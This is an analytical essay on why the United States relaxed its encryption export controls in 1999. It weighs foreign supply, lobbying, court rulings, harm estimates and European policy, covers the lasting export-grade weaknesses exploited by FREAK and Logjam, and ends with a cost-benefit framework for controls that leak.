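A reporter at the briefing reminded Hamre that he and others had repeatedly testified against SAFE, describing the same dangers that Reno now expected, and asked what had changed in the last few months. Hamre replied that SAFE and PROTECT would have abolished the technical review and the reports on foreign sales, which the new policy kept. That was a real difference, and it explains why he preferred the new policy to the bills, but not why the administration had spent years restricting exports by key length, industry and country if review and reporting were enough.

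Both officials also refused to call the change a relaxation. Reno had said in her prepared remarks that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", but when a reporter asked later in the briefing whether she would describe it that way, she answered "No." When asked how she could support the change after opposing it for so long, she described a year of talks with industry and the plan for the technical center. Neither she nor Hamre offered new evidence that encryption was less dangerous than they had said before.

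The Defense Department's reasons are more convincing than the Justice Department's. Defense had already committed money to its own security, and it kept the restrictions it cared about most. When a reporter asked why exports to foreign governments would still need licenses, Commerce Secretary William Daley began to talk about foreign policy considerations. Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it." The department seems to have decided which losses it could accept, which fits the intelligence agencies' declining support for controls that helped the police more than the agencies.

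Hamre's claim about the first draft proves less than he intended. If the Defense Department expected Congress to pass SAFE, it had good reason to write a milder policy first. The department's growing dependence on commercial networks does not explain why officials acted in September 1999, because that dependence had been growing for 20 years. Cohen and colleagues listed several pressures that had made the old policy hard to sustain, including better foreign products, new ways of distributing software and American companies' fears for their markets. They emphasized the security benefits of encryption, but never suggested that those benefits alone would have been enough to change the policy.

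There is little sign that the FBI had changed its mind. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI director "never understood" the case for letting American companies sell encryption. The evidence of harm to criminal investigations was thin and mostly public, yet the officials responsible for those investigations seem to have been the hardest to persuade. If a new view of the harm drove the policy change, it was probably the view held at the Pentagon and the White House.

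### Early calm and later trouble

For some years, the people who thought the harm was modest seemed to be right. The Cipher Brief, a news site popular with former intelligence officers, judges in a retrospective that the damage to intelligence collection was minimal. Very few people used encryption because it cost extra, was difficult to set up and slowed computers down. Meanwhile, so much communication moved onto the internet that the intelligence agencies enjoyed a "golden age". The site gives no figures for this, and most of the relevant ones are presumably secret.

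Its explanation applies to the benefit of releasing strong encryption as well as the harm, since both depended on use and both were slow to arrive. If few people used strong encryption after 2000, few got the protection that was supposed to justify releasing it.

Police wiretaps show the same delay. As late as 2015, state investigators encountered encryption in only seven wiretaps, down from 22 the year before, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). But the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2021) counted 398 encrypted wiretaps in 2020, about one for every six that judges authorized, and investigators could not read the messages in 383 of them.

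Baker had these later years in mind when he told Jarvis and Martin in early 2021 that "we were right". Criminals and terrorists were misusing unbreakable encryption, he said, and the world was only beginning to feel the results. He has a strong case that police would one day face messages they could not read. But police can solve crimes without reading every message, and the investigators Denning and Baugh questioned had often managed with other evidence. The benefits of encryption had also grown along with the harm, since by 2021 it was protecting hospitals, satellites and pacemakers.

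Officials had been warned of this by 1999. Two years earlier, Denning and Baugh had told the Senate that criminals would use encryption more and that well-designed products would be impossible to break. The administration ended the controls anyway. It may have expected its new tools to keep up, cared less about losses far in the future, or been under pressures that had little to do with the size of the harm.

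## How far the controls worked while they were in force

Janet Reno warned in September 1999 that more criminals would start using encryption, which implied that the controls had been stopping some of them. Critics had said for years that the controls stopped nobody. Both could be partly right, because the same rules could have different effects on a trafficker with a copy of PGP, a Swiss software company and an office worker who used whatever encryption came with the browser.

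After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which the government never expected to keep from foreigners forever. The second was to give the government a detailed look at what American companies were building, since companies had to show their products to get permission to export them. A fair test of the controls is therefore how much they delayed the spread of strong encryption, and for whom.

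### PGP as background noise

The controls had failed against determined individuals by the early 1990s. The National Research Council thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download an encryption program from the internet. Companies checked the internet addresses of people downloading strong American browsers, but foreigners could easily get around the checks, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in a blog post, *Attack of the week* (2015). The major powers designed their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect.

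Former officials told Jarvis and Martin that individual users had not worried them much. Bruce McConnell said that policy circles regarded PGP as "background noise" and that commercial products were a much greater threat to intelligence. Dorothy Denning thought PGP had no effect on the key escrow policy because it was far too hard for the average person to use. Stewart Baker said that the NSA would have settled for keeping larger companies out of encryption. But he added that PGP "was the beginning", so the agency did not think it would stay harmless.

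These are memories from more than 20 years later, and some other evidence seems to conflict with them. The government investigated Zimmermann for almost three years, and the NSA reportedly worried about PGP's source code. The memories and this evidence are compatible if officials worried less about PGP's users than about what programmers at larger companies might learn from the code.

An agency that intercepts foreign traffic in bulk can tolerate a few users of strong encryption. If one message in ten thousand is unreadable, the agency can still read the rest, and the encryption draws attention to the sender because hardly anyone else uses it. Analysts can record everything that person sends and look for another way to read it, such as guessing a badly chosen password. They can also see whom the person writes to, because encrypting a message does not hide its recipient. Diffie and Landau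 think that such patterns of contact have been more useful against terrorists than the contents of messages. If half of all messages were strongly encrypted, the agency could read far fewer of them, and encryption would no longer make a sender stand out.

However, the number of unreadable messages matters less than who sent them. A few messages about a hostile government's weapons program could be worth more than millions of ordinary ones. The National Research Council noted the argument that the rogue states of most interest to American intelligence were also the least likely to hesitate to pirate American software. The controls could do little against such targets if they were careful about security, but were more useful against the many foreign officials, companies and criminals who were not.

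### Foreign suppliers without a popular product

Hundreds of foreign encryption products were on sale by the mid-1990s, but most were separate security programs that a customer had to buy and learn to use. The National Research Council found that very few foreign companies sold products such as e-mail systems or databases with encryption built in. It cited the 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption, and accepted that finding even though both agencies were defending the controls. People use a separate program less often than a feature of software they already have, so the foreign products did less damage to intelligence collection than one would expect from their number.

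Some foreign encryption products were also weaker than they looked. The Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of several products from a survey that critics of the controls often cited. One British program accepted a key of a single character. A Danish one used DES, which has 56-bit keys, but made the user type the key as eight ordinary characters. A user who typed only lowercase letters had 26^8 possible keys, or about 209 billion, which is less than a fifth of the number of 40-bit keys. The product could therefore be easier to break than American software with 40-bit keys. The committee did not think that American security programs were better on average, so its finding is a reason to doubt the advertised security of products from any country.

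Foreign companies could have avoided much of this work by adding their own encryption to popular American products. The State Department and the NSA tried to prevent this by controlling even products that contained no encryption but had an interface for adding it. One major American vendor, which sold its main product in modules, couldn't find a sensible way to make a version that qualified for easy export, so its American customers got much weaker encryption than they otherwise would have.

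There were legal ways around this restriction. An American company could sell the source code of a product without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which could add encryption and resell it. By 1998, many American companies had similar partnerships abroad. The controls had delayed foreign competition in the products that mattered most, but American companies were now helping their foreign partners catch up.

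### The 40-bit browser

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, call them "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption both abroad and at home. The controls affected Americans because many companies sold the same weakened products everywhere.

In early 1996 Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser in American shops that could use 128-bit keys. It limited the version on its internet site to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Americans could legally use either, but downloading was so much more convenient that the weak version was far more common in the United States, according to the National Research Council. Microsoft likewise shipped version 4 of its Windows NT operating system with 40-bit encryption everywhere. American customers could replace this with stronger encryption, but the Council expected that many would not.

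The Council found that writing a second version with longer keys cost relatively little. Most of the extra expense came later, from marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products. The controls also affected some free software. Universities and others distributed Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people on a network, as source code over the internet. Export rules were supposed to be lenient toward programs that only checked identity, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages. To stay out of trouble, most sites removed all of its encryption code, including the part it needed to check identity.

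In a written statement to the Council's committee in December 1995, the FBI acknowledged that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products sold in the United States. The FBI wanted the controls to work, so it had some reason to exaggerate their effect. But the admission was also awkward, because no law allowed the government to restrict encryption within the country.

Keys of 40 bits gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, broke a message sent with Netscape's exportable encryption in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same in eight days with one $83,000 machine, which could have tried every key in about 15 days. A government with a thousand such machines could break almost 48,000 messages a year on average.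 Breaking a message encrypted with a 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long.

The government made an exception for banks because it thought the world's financial system deserved strong protection. It had long allowed companies to export encryption of any strength in products designed only for banking, but browsers did not qualify because they had many other uses. Netscape and Microsoft therefore included 128-bit encryption in their exported browsers but locked it unless the browser connected to a bank that held a special digital certificate. In early 1998, a customer in Munich could check a bank balance with 128-bit encryption and then use the same browser to buy a book with only 40-bit encryption.

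The exported browsers already carried the strong encryption code abroad, but most foreign users still got weak encryption most of the time. The control worked because it determined what the software did unless someone made an effort to change it. This is a problem for the argument that a control fails once the code gets out.

It is harder to know how much the controls reduced the use of encryption. Diffie and Landau mention two other obstacles, the technical difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the weak market for it. The National Research Council noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, and thought that both the controls and a lack of concern about security were probably to blame. Use also remained low for years after the controls ended, which suggests that they had not been the main obstacle. The controls' effect on the strength of the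 encryption that people did use is much clearer, because companies shipped weakened browsers abroad until the January 2000 rule allowed them to stop.

### Weak settings that lasted until 2015

American websites had to serve browsers with strong encryption and browsers with weakened encryption, so Netscape designed its security protocol, SSL, to let the browser and the website first agree on the best encryption that both supported. Websites therefore kept weak "export-grade" settings available, including public keys of only 512 bits. (Public keys must be much longer than secret keys because mathematical shortcuts make public keys easier to break.) After 2000 there was little need for these settings, but many websites kept them to stay compatible with old software.

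In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK. *Attack of the week* explains how it worked. An attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption, and the website replied with a 512-bit key. The browser had not asked for a weak key and should have rejected it, but a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it. Breaking the key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing time. Many websites each kept using the same weak key until their server restarted, so an attacker who broke it once could read and alter many visitors' connections.

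Scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade keys when researchers announced the attack. About a week later, 6.5 percent did. The vulnerable sites included the FBI's tip-reporting page and the NSA's website.

A second attack, Logjam, used a flaw in the protocol itself. In the Diffie-Hellman method, a browser and a website use a large prime number to create a shared key, and the export rules had limited this prime to 512 bits. In experiments from early 2015, described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week on calculations for each of the two most common primes. They could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Their method worked against 8.4 percent of the secure websites among the million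 most popular domains.

The researchers had to trick modern browsers into choosing the export-grade settings, so neither attack shows that people were still using 40-bit encryption in 2015. But companies had built an American licensing rule so thoroughly into the world's software that parts of it were still there 15 years later. This would not have happened if the industry had ignored the rule. The controls also left behind a security risk that nobody seems to have taken into account in the 1990s.

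### What the Commerce Department reported

The Export Administration Act required the Commerce Department to analyze whether its foreign policy controls were likely to work and whether it could enforce them. The department's Bureau of Export Administration did this for encryption in its annual foreign policy reports. *Encryption*, a chapter of the 1999 report, covers the rules in force just before the White House announced its new policy in September 1999. The *2000 Foreign Policy Report* came out after that announcement but before the new regulations, and the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* covers the looser rules.

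| Report | Foreign availability | Likely success | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Claims that foreign products were widely available were not entirely accurate | The controls achieved their purpose | The United States could enforce them effectively |
| 2000 | Foreign use and development were growing | The controls could be very effective, because few countries could make sophisticated products and most of those shared American concerns | No finding |
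| 2001 | Foreign use and development were growing | The controls could still be very effective, although more countries could make such products, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption | Some transfers were hard to detect, and open-source software was harder to control than proprietary software |

The Bureau was judging its own work, so its confidence in 1999 is weak evidence. It acknowledged 656 foreign products but replied that American encryption was generally better and that American companies dominated the market. Yet it also said that few if any customers checked encryption quality before buying, and that they chose by price, features and advertised strength. If so, better American quality would not stop them from choosing a foreign product that advertised longer keys.

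The admissions in the 2001 report are more credible because they did not help the Bureau's case. The report distinguishes between software that anyone could share on the internet and commercial sales, which left a trail investigators could follow. But by then the government had already given up most control over published source code, which made it easier to admit that such control was hard to enforce.

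The Bureau's licensing figures understate the effect of the controls. In the 1998 fiscal year, the Bureau received 1,753 applications to export encryption and denied only 13. But companies had told the National Research Council that they often did not apply because officials had warned them they would be refused. The denials would also omit any company that weakened its product to avoid needing a license.

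All three reports reprint the part of Executive Order 13026, which Clinton signed in November 1996, that kept the controls even where comparable foreign products existed. The order also stated that letting the public or the courts examine the facts about foreign availability would reveal classified information. One plausible reason is that, to prove a foreign product was not really comparable, the NSA might have had to reveal that it could break the product, and customers would then have stopped using it. But the clause also protected officials from having to defend a weak argument, because no judge would ask them to explain why the foreign products that critics had counted did not matter.

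The order made more sense for mass-market software than for PGP. A foreign encryption program that few people used did not replace the encryption in a popular American browser, so controlling the browser could still protect intelligence gathering. This reasoning held only as long as no foreign company produced a popular alternative and no American company found a way to supply one from abroad.

Officials had begun to doubt this well before 1999. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that by late 1997 the general feeling in government was that the horses were "out of the barn" and there was little point in holding back American industry. The limits on exported browsers lasted two more years and companies obeyed them, so this view was premature as a description of what ordinary people were using, though more accurate as a forecast, given what foreign partners and open-source volunteers were already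 doing.

By September 1999, the controls had long since failed to keep strong encryption from determined individuals, and they were failing to hold back foreign suppliers. They still limited the default strength of encryption in American mass-market products, but that limit would have become less useful as customers gained good alternatives. The National Research Council had warned that businesses rarely replace software once they depend on it, so each customer who chose a foreign product might be beyond the reach of the controls for years. Officials gave up a control that still had some value, but they had reason to think that value would not last.

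## Which explanation fits the timing and the experience of other countries

Even if officials expected the controls to lose their value, that does not explain why they gave up most of them in September 1999. All four causes had been at work for years while the controls stayed in place. By that September, PGP had been abroad for eight years and software companies had been complaining to Congress for at least six. Bernstein's first court victory and the National Research Council's call for looser rules both dated from 1996.

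A cause is sufficient if it would have ended the controls by itself, and necessary if the controls would have survived without it. A cause that is neither can still contribute. The years before 1999 help test sufficiency, although a cause that was too weak to end the controls in 1993 may have grown stronger by 1999. Other countries help test necessity, because several European governments also loosened their encryption rules, although American courts and Congress could not force them to.

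### Why the controls lasted so long

In her 2004 MIT master's thesis, *U.S. export controls on encryption technology*, Hung argued that similar foreign products had removed most of the controls' security benefit by the late 1980s and early 1990s, and asked why the rules survived until 1999. Part of her answer is regulatory capture, which normally means that an industry dominates the officials who regulate it. Here, she thought, the NSA had captured the presidency and the most important committees in Congress. Software companies and civil liberties groups needed years to build a lobby that could compete with the NSA.

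*Managing Uncertainty* (Hung 2008), the doctoral dissertation that grew out of the thesis, gives the NSA more credit. Hung argues that by the early 1990s the agency no longer expected to stop strong encryption and instead tried to delay it while improving its codebreaking. It used every tactic it could find, from export reviews to the Clipper chip. People replace software only every few years, so each copy of a popular program with weak encryption helped the agency until its owner replaced it. Hung admits that nobody can say how many years the NSA gained, and she infers its strategy mostly from its behavior.

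The two versions are hard to reconcile. If the controls were still delaying strong encryption in the mid-1990s, they still had a security benefit, and officials could have kept them for that reason rather than because of capture. The later version fits better with the weakened browsers that companies were still exporting. Even in 2008, though, Hung wrote that by 1998 the controls were nearly useless because they stopped almost nobody except "the average international computer user". But keeping strong encryption from ordinary users abroad would have been quite useful to an agency that searches foreign traffic in bulk.

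Hung also describes an early test of industry's power. In November 1993 Maria Cantwell, a new member of the House whose constituents included Microsoft, introduced a bill to exempt mass-market software from the export rules. Bill Gates told the House Intelligence Committee that the rules were nonsense. In July 1994, two days before a vote on the bill, Gore's staff told Cantwell that if she dropped it, the administration would look for an alternative to Clipper, perhaps one that worked in software and left the keys with private companies. She got the promise in a letter and dropped the bill. The White House had not consulted the NSA or the FBI, and it tried to retract the letter after newspapers printed it.

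The 40-bit limit survived all this. Industry already had the support of its richest company, a willing sponsor and a good argument, yet the administration placated it with a letter that did not promise to change the export rules. By 1999 more than half the House was sponsoring a similar bill, so the lobby had become much stronger. If lobbying was ever enough to end the controls, it was only in the late 1990s.

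The fear of foreign enemies had also faded early. At the October 1993 hearing on encryption exports, Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, said that five years earlier he would have scolded the witnesses for putting profit ahead of national security, but that the Cold War was over and it was time to move on. The government still kept most of the controls for another six years.

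### What changed in 1998 and 1999

The growth of electronic commerce is the best explanation of why old complaints became more influential. Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the forces behind the change, because it created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore and made information harder to control. But because internet commerce grew year by year, it explains why the pressure kept rising and does little to explain why the government gave way that September.

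The September 1998 compromise was also a poor one. That year the EFF spent about $210,000 on a machine that broke a message encrypted with DES, according to Hung. Any moderately rich company or criminal gang could therefore break the 56-bit encryption that the White House had just freed for export. Diffie and Landau call the concession "too little, too late". Customers wanted 128-bit encryption, which cost them no more than 56-bit. No key length in between suited both them and the NSA, so the next concession was always likely to be large.

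Several political and legal events in 1999 could have triggered the reversal. The bills in Congress had more support than ever, but McCullagh doubted that the prospect of a House vote could explain the change. Clinton had threatened a veto, and opponents in the Senate could have blocked a vote with a filibuster, by refusing to end debate. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Bernstein in May, but the government was still fighting the case.

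Gore's presidential campaign is a plausible reason for settling the matter before the election year. Gore had announced the key recovery policy in 1996. Diffie and Landau note that people saw Silicon Valley's support as crucial to his campaign, and that the administration's policy was hostile to Silicon Valley. McCullagh pointed out that Gore was in Silicon Valley around the time of the White House announcement, but he also thought that technology executives cared more about internet taxes and their liability for the Year 2000 computer bug. The campaign cannot be the whole reason, since a candidate who expected voters to blame him for helping terrorists would have had a strong incentive to leave the controls alone.

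### The search for allies

The administration could try to counter foreign competition by persuading other governments to adopt similar limits. If German and Swiss companies had to follow the same rules as American ones, American companies would lose few sales to them, and foreign buyers would have fewer other places to get encryption. A working international agreement would therefore have weakened both the argument that the controls hurt American sales and the argument that they failed to contain encryption.

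American officials first sought international approval for key escrow at the OECD, which began discussing encryption in 1996. France supported escrow. Britain did too, according to Jarvis and Martin, until the Labour government that took office in 1997 backed away. Canada, Denmark, Finland and others opposed it on civil liberties grounds. The OECD's March 1997 guidelines included promoting the use of cryptography among their aims and left its development largely to the market. Hung calls the result "an unmitigated disaster" for the administration.

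The Clinton administration seemed to do better with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 33 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998, the members removed controls on encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, but they also agreed to control mass-market software with keys above 64 bits, which the arrangement had not previously covered. The Commerce Department said that this closed "a significant loophole", in a statement published in USIS's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998). Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the administration and recall that export restrictions looked likely to stay. Nine months before the American reversal, then, 33 governments had formally extended controls to software that anyone could copy, so it is unlikely that they all thought the attempt was hopeless.

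The German economics ministry described the same meeting as a defeat for the United States. In a press release translated by Kuner (1998) in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, it announced that the members had relaxed export controls and prevented new restrictions. The 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless the members renewed it. Software in the public domain remained exempt, and the states that wanted special treatment for key recovery products did not get it.

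Both governments could claim success because the Wassenaar agreement let each member decide how to apply the common list. Its Cold War predecessor, COCOM, had let members review and veto one another's exports. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that Wassenaar had no such mechanism.

Hung compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each party gains more by defecting. Suppose every member would rather that nobody exported strong encryption than that everybody did. If the others hold back, a country that sells wins their customers. If the others sell, a country that holds back loses customers without stopping the exports. Each country does better by selling in both cases, so without some penalty everyone sells. German companies were already doing good business with customers that American companies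 could not supply.

This is a fair description of the competition, but it wrongly assumes that all the members wanted the same thing. The German government soon declared that it would actively help strong encryption spread. Better monitoring or penalties might have held together a group of countries that all wanted controls, but would not have given Germany a reason to want controls.

The US kept pressing for controls. The article *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet*, in the German online magazine Telepolis, includes the text of a letter that Janet Reno sent to the German justice minister, Herta Däubler-Gmelin, at the end of May 1999. Reno warned that some Wassenaar members still did not control encryption software on the internet, and that this would "render Wassenaar's controls immaterial". German officials would not confirm that the letter existed, but an adviser at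 the economics ministry said that controls on freely available software would contradict German policy.

If the letter is genuine, Reno accepted a large part of the argument about containment but drew the opposite conclusion, that a leak was a reason to close the gap. The letter came about three weeks after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit, and McCullagh reports that Reno was still warning Congress about commercial encryption in July. Either the administration changed its position very late, or Reno kept defending a policy her colleagues were already preparing to drop.

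### France, Germany and Echelon

France, which had been the main American ally on key escrow, made the most dramatic change. It had outlawed most uses of encryption inside the country and required key escrow for much of the rest, according to *Busy days on the crypto front* (Bradner, 1999). On 19 January 1999, six weeks after the Wassenaar meeting, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that people would be free to use encryption. New legislation would take time, so the government would immediately raise the limit for unrestricted use from 40 bits to 128.

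Jospin's reasons resembled the American ones. A translation that Enzo (1999) sent to a cryptography mailing list mentions confidential communications and electronic commerce, and Bradner reports that the announcement also described control as futile. *Industry welcomes Internet liberalisation* (Iskandar and Owen, 1999) reported that telephone companies, software makers and retailers welcomed the decision, which had been one of Jospin's first pledges when he formed his government in 1997. Jospin also promised the police better technical tools, much as Reno did eight months later.

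German ministers had agreed in October 1997 not to restrict encryption during that parliament. On 2 June 1999 the cabinet went further and approved a policy that all the relevant ministries supported, including the interior ministry, which had previously disagreed with the economics ministry about restrictions. In its statement (translated in Kuner 1999, *Announcement of German Government Crypto Policy*), the cabinet promised to keep encryption freely available in Germany and to make German manufacturers more competitive. It acknowledged that criminals would use encryption more as it became easier to use, but misuse had not yet been a serious problem for German prosecutors, and ministers planned to review the question in two years.

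The German statement is some of the best evidence that the harm was modest. American officials never said so plainly when they changed US policy. But the German cabinet also gave commercial reasons, and Germany had less intelligence to lose than the United States, so the US government could have held a similar view of crime and still decided differently.

In Britain, a Cabinet Office task force concluded in May 1999 that making key escrow a condition of licensing would not give the police a reasonable amount of assured access to messages. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (1999), a think tank, welcomed the report. Someone who thought encryption was harmful could still accept this argument that escrow would not work.

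Diffie and Landau say that a large part in the European story was played by Echelon, a network that the United States and Britain ran with other English-speaking countries to intercept communications, especially those carried by satellite. Reports for the European Parliament in January 1998 and April 1999 drew attention to it, and many Europeans concluded that its purpose was to steal commercial secrets. The American government denied passing secret intelligence to American companies, but in March 2000 James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, publicly acknowledged that the system did some economic spying. In Diffie and Landau's account, the affair united governments as different as Denmark's, which had no controls, and France's, which had strict ones, in wanting protection from American eavesdropping.

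The dates do not fit this account very well. The OECD guidelines, Jospin's pledge and the first German agreement all date from 1997, before either report appeared. Echelon therefore cannot have started the European resistance, though it probably strengthened it. The French text circulated in *France Allows 128 Bit Crypto* (Young, 1999) mentions the growth of electronic espionage as a reason for the change. In *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance*, a study for the European Parliament, Leprevost also warns that governments could use surveillance for industrial espionage. After such warnings, any European minister who agreed to weaker encryption at Washington's request would have had to justify the decision.

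### What Europe says about American courts and lobbyists

In June 2000 the European Union moved to loosen its encryption export controls, which would have given European companies easier terms than American ones. The White House matched the change within weeks, though no new court ruling or bill was forcing it to act and nothing in that time had made encryption look less dangerous.

Dropping the 30-day wait is the clearest evidence that foreign competition could change American policy by itself. But the step was small, and the government had already promised to respond to any European change. Helping exporters would not necessarily have been enough reason to lift controls on 128-bit encryption.

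European governments did all this without anything like the Bernstein ruling or the SAFE bill, so a government can decide to loosen its rules without American courts or an American lobbying campaign. The comparison does not prove that the United States would have acted without them, since it had the largest interception system to protect and may have needed a harder push. The comparison is also not evidence against the influence of commercial interests in general, because European businesses wanted looser rules too, and France and Germany both cited electronic commerce.

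Europe is an imperfect test for two further reasons. France lifted limits on the domestic use of encryption. The United States had never had such limits, so only the 2000 opening closely matches the American export rules. The governments were also watching each other. German and French policy made the American controls less useful and American companies' complaints about European rivals more convincing. The European decisions were therefore among the causes of the American one, and cannot count as fully independent examples.

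Ease of copying does not by itself make a government repeal its encryption controls. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which was campaigning against controls, wrote to some 230 countries and territories for its survey *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*. The survey found about ten that restricted the domestic use of encryption, including China, Russia, Israel, Pakistan and Singapore, although the code was as easy to copy there as in France. It also reported that many of these countries did not appear to enforce their restrictions, so a government can evidently keep a rule long after it has stopped having much effect.

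### Senator Gregg's proposal

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called for new controls on encryption. According to Diffie and Landau, neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea after several weeks. That October Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave police and intelligence agencies wider surveillance powers, so its members were willing to act against terrorism.

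Fear of terrorism had risen further and faster than at any time in the 1990s, yet none of the controls came back, so perceived danger alone doesn't explain encryption policy. The likely reason is that banks, shops and the government itself now relied on strong encryption, and taking it away would have been far more disruptive than withholding it in the first place.

Those who think the modest harm decided the matter can reply that terrorism had become more frightening, but nobody had shown that encryption made it more so. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. Intercepted messages had led the agencies to worry about a major attack that summer, and investigators later caught several members of al-Qaeda by tracking supposedly anonymous cell phones. Officials had already weighed the terrorist threat when they relaxed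 the rules in 2000, and they had since learned little new about encryption itself. Gregg's failure is therefore strong evidence against the idea that general alarm determines policy, but weaker evidence against the idea that officials weigh the particular harm a technology does.

The proposal's failure does not prove that the controls were unenforceable. Congress dropped the idea before anyone drafted detailed rules or tried to apply them. Some members may have stayed silent because they thought new controls would be useless, and others because they thought the controls would work but cost too much. Many probably had more urgent things to do that autumn.

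### How the causes worked together

Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal to several forces, including the internet, open-source software, the doubtful legality of restricting published code, and the military's wish to buy secure commercial products. Elsewhere they add Congress, Gore's campaign and European anger. They call the internet the most conspicuous of these forces but do not rank the rest. This makes their account hard to fault, but it also makes it difficult to predict from it what a government would do if one of the forces were missing.

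Hung gives the main role to the alliance of software companies and civil liberties groups, and treats foreign products mostly as something its lobbyists could point to. Pednekar-Magal and Shields, whom Jarvis and Martin quote, suggest that the administration might have persuaded Congress to accept Clipper if it had found widespread support among other governments. Jarvis and Martin reply that a treaty would not have removed the constitutional problems or Congress's concerns about privacy. That is true, but a treaty would have answered the complaint that foreigners were taking American sales, a complaint they themselves consider decisive.

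These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the causes depended on one another. If a German engineering firm wants e-mail software with 128-bit encryption and only an American company can supply it, refusing the export loses that company a sale but keeps the firm's messages readable. Once a Swiss company sells an equally good product, refusing the export still loses the American company the sale but no longer keeps the messages readable.

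Commercial demand also made foreign supply matter more. Foreign products already existed in the early 1990s, but the sales at stake were small, so keeping a control that only partly worked cost little. Together, foreign supply and commercial demand weakened the policy much more than either could have alone. Hung thinks that many, perhaps most, of the members of Congress who changed their minds did so because lobbyists convinced them that the controls no longer kept encryption from foreigners.

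The same lobbyists told Congress that weak encryption left power grids and air traffic control open to attack. One White House policy maker, quoted by Hung, later described a choice between people dying when terrorists shot down an airliner and people dying when hackers took over the floodgates of the Grand Coulee Dam. Officials who saw the choice this way could support ending the controls even if they thought encryption was dangerous, as long as they doubted that the controls made the country safer overall, and foreign encryption products gave them more reason for doubt.

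The table covers the four main explanations and the two other influences that changed most between 1998 and 2000. Its judgments about whether each one was necessary apply to the US decision of September 1999. They are less certain than the judgments about whether each was sufficient, because no one can observe what would have happened without a given cause.

| Cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Likely role |
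|---|---|---|---|
| The code could not be contained | Foreign products multiplied, open-source software had no manufacturer to license, and Reno feared that the internet would defeat Wassenaar | PGP was abroad from 1991, the controls still weakened popular browsers until 2000, and 33 countries extended controls in 1998 | Probably necessary, because foreign supply made lost sales look pointless; not sufficient |
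| Lost sales and lobbying | Support in Congress grew with the internet economy, and the United States matched Europe's rules within weeks in 2000 | Cantwell's bill failed in 1994, and Europe acted without an American-style campaign | Commercial pressure was probably necessary; not sufficient without foreign supply |
| Court rulings | The new rules freed source code, which the judges had protected, before object code | The government kept its rules after earlier defeats, and Europe relaxed without similar rulings | Contributory, mainly for published source code |
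| Modest harm | The National Research Council and the German cabinet both saw more benefit than danger, and the Pentagon needed secure commercial products | Reno and the FBI still expected serious harm, and the alarm of 2001 did not bring controls back | Possibly necessary, since nobody tested the policy against a much graver danger; not sufficient |
| Allies' refusal to restrict encryption | France and Germany moved away from the American position in the nine months before the reversal | European resistance dated from 1997, and Wassenaar still allowed controls | Contributory, and a good fit for the timing |
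| Gore's campaign | He needed Silicon Valley, and the announcement came before the election year | Technology executives had other priorities, and the campaign gave no reason to relax unless the controls were already unpopular | Contributory to the timing at most |

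## Whether a graver danger can justify a control that leaks

In the 1990s, people who thought the encryption controls leaked too much and people who thought encryption did little harm usually both wanted to drop the controls. They might disagree about a more dangerous technology, because a leaky control that isn't worth having against a small harm could be worth having against a great one.

### Harm, share and cost

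Nieman Watchdog, a Harvard site for journalists, gives a formula for judging security spending. The benefit of a measure is the probability of a successful attack, multiplied by the losses it would cause, multiplied by the reduction in risk. The measure is worth having if the benefit exceeds the cost. For an export control, this becomes:

net value = (harm expected without the control × share of that harm the control prevents) − cost of the control

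The expected harm combines how bad the misuse would be with how likely it is. The cost includes lost sales, enforcement and any good uses the control blocks, such as people protecting themselves with stronger encryption. The numbers in this table, like the other made-up numbers below, are in arbitrary units and are not estimates for encryption or AI.

| Harm without the control | Share prevented | Benefit | Cost | Net value |
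|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Suppose a control imposes a burden of 5, measured in the same units as the harm it is meant to prevent. If it prevents 2 percent of the harm, it isn't worth imposing when the harm is 100, because it prevents only 2, but it is when the harm is 1,000, because it prevents 20. If it prevents none of the harm, the result is a net loss of 5 however large the harm is.

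The break-even share is the share of the harm a control must prevent for its benefit to equal its cost. It is the cost divided by the harm, so a control that costs 5 must prevent 5 percent of a harm of 100, or 0.5 percent of a harm of 1,000. With a harm of 1,000, the control could let through 99 percent and still prevent 10, twice its cost.

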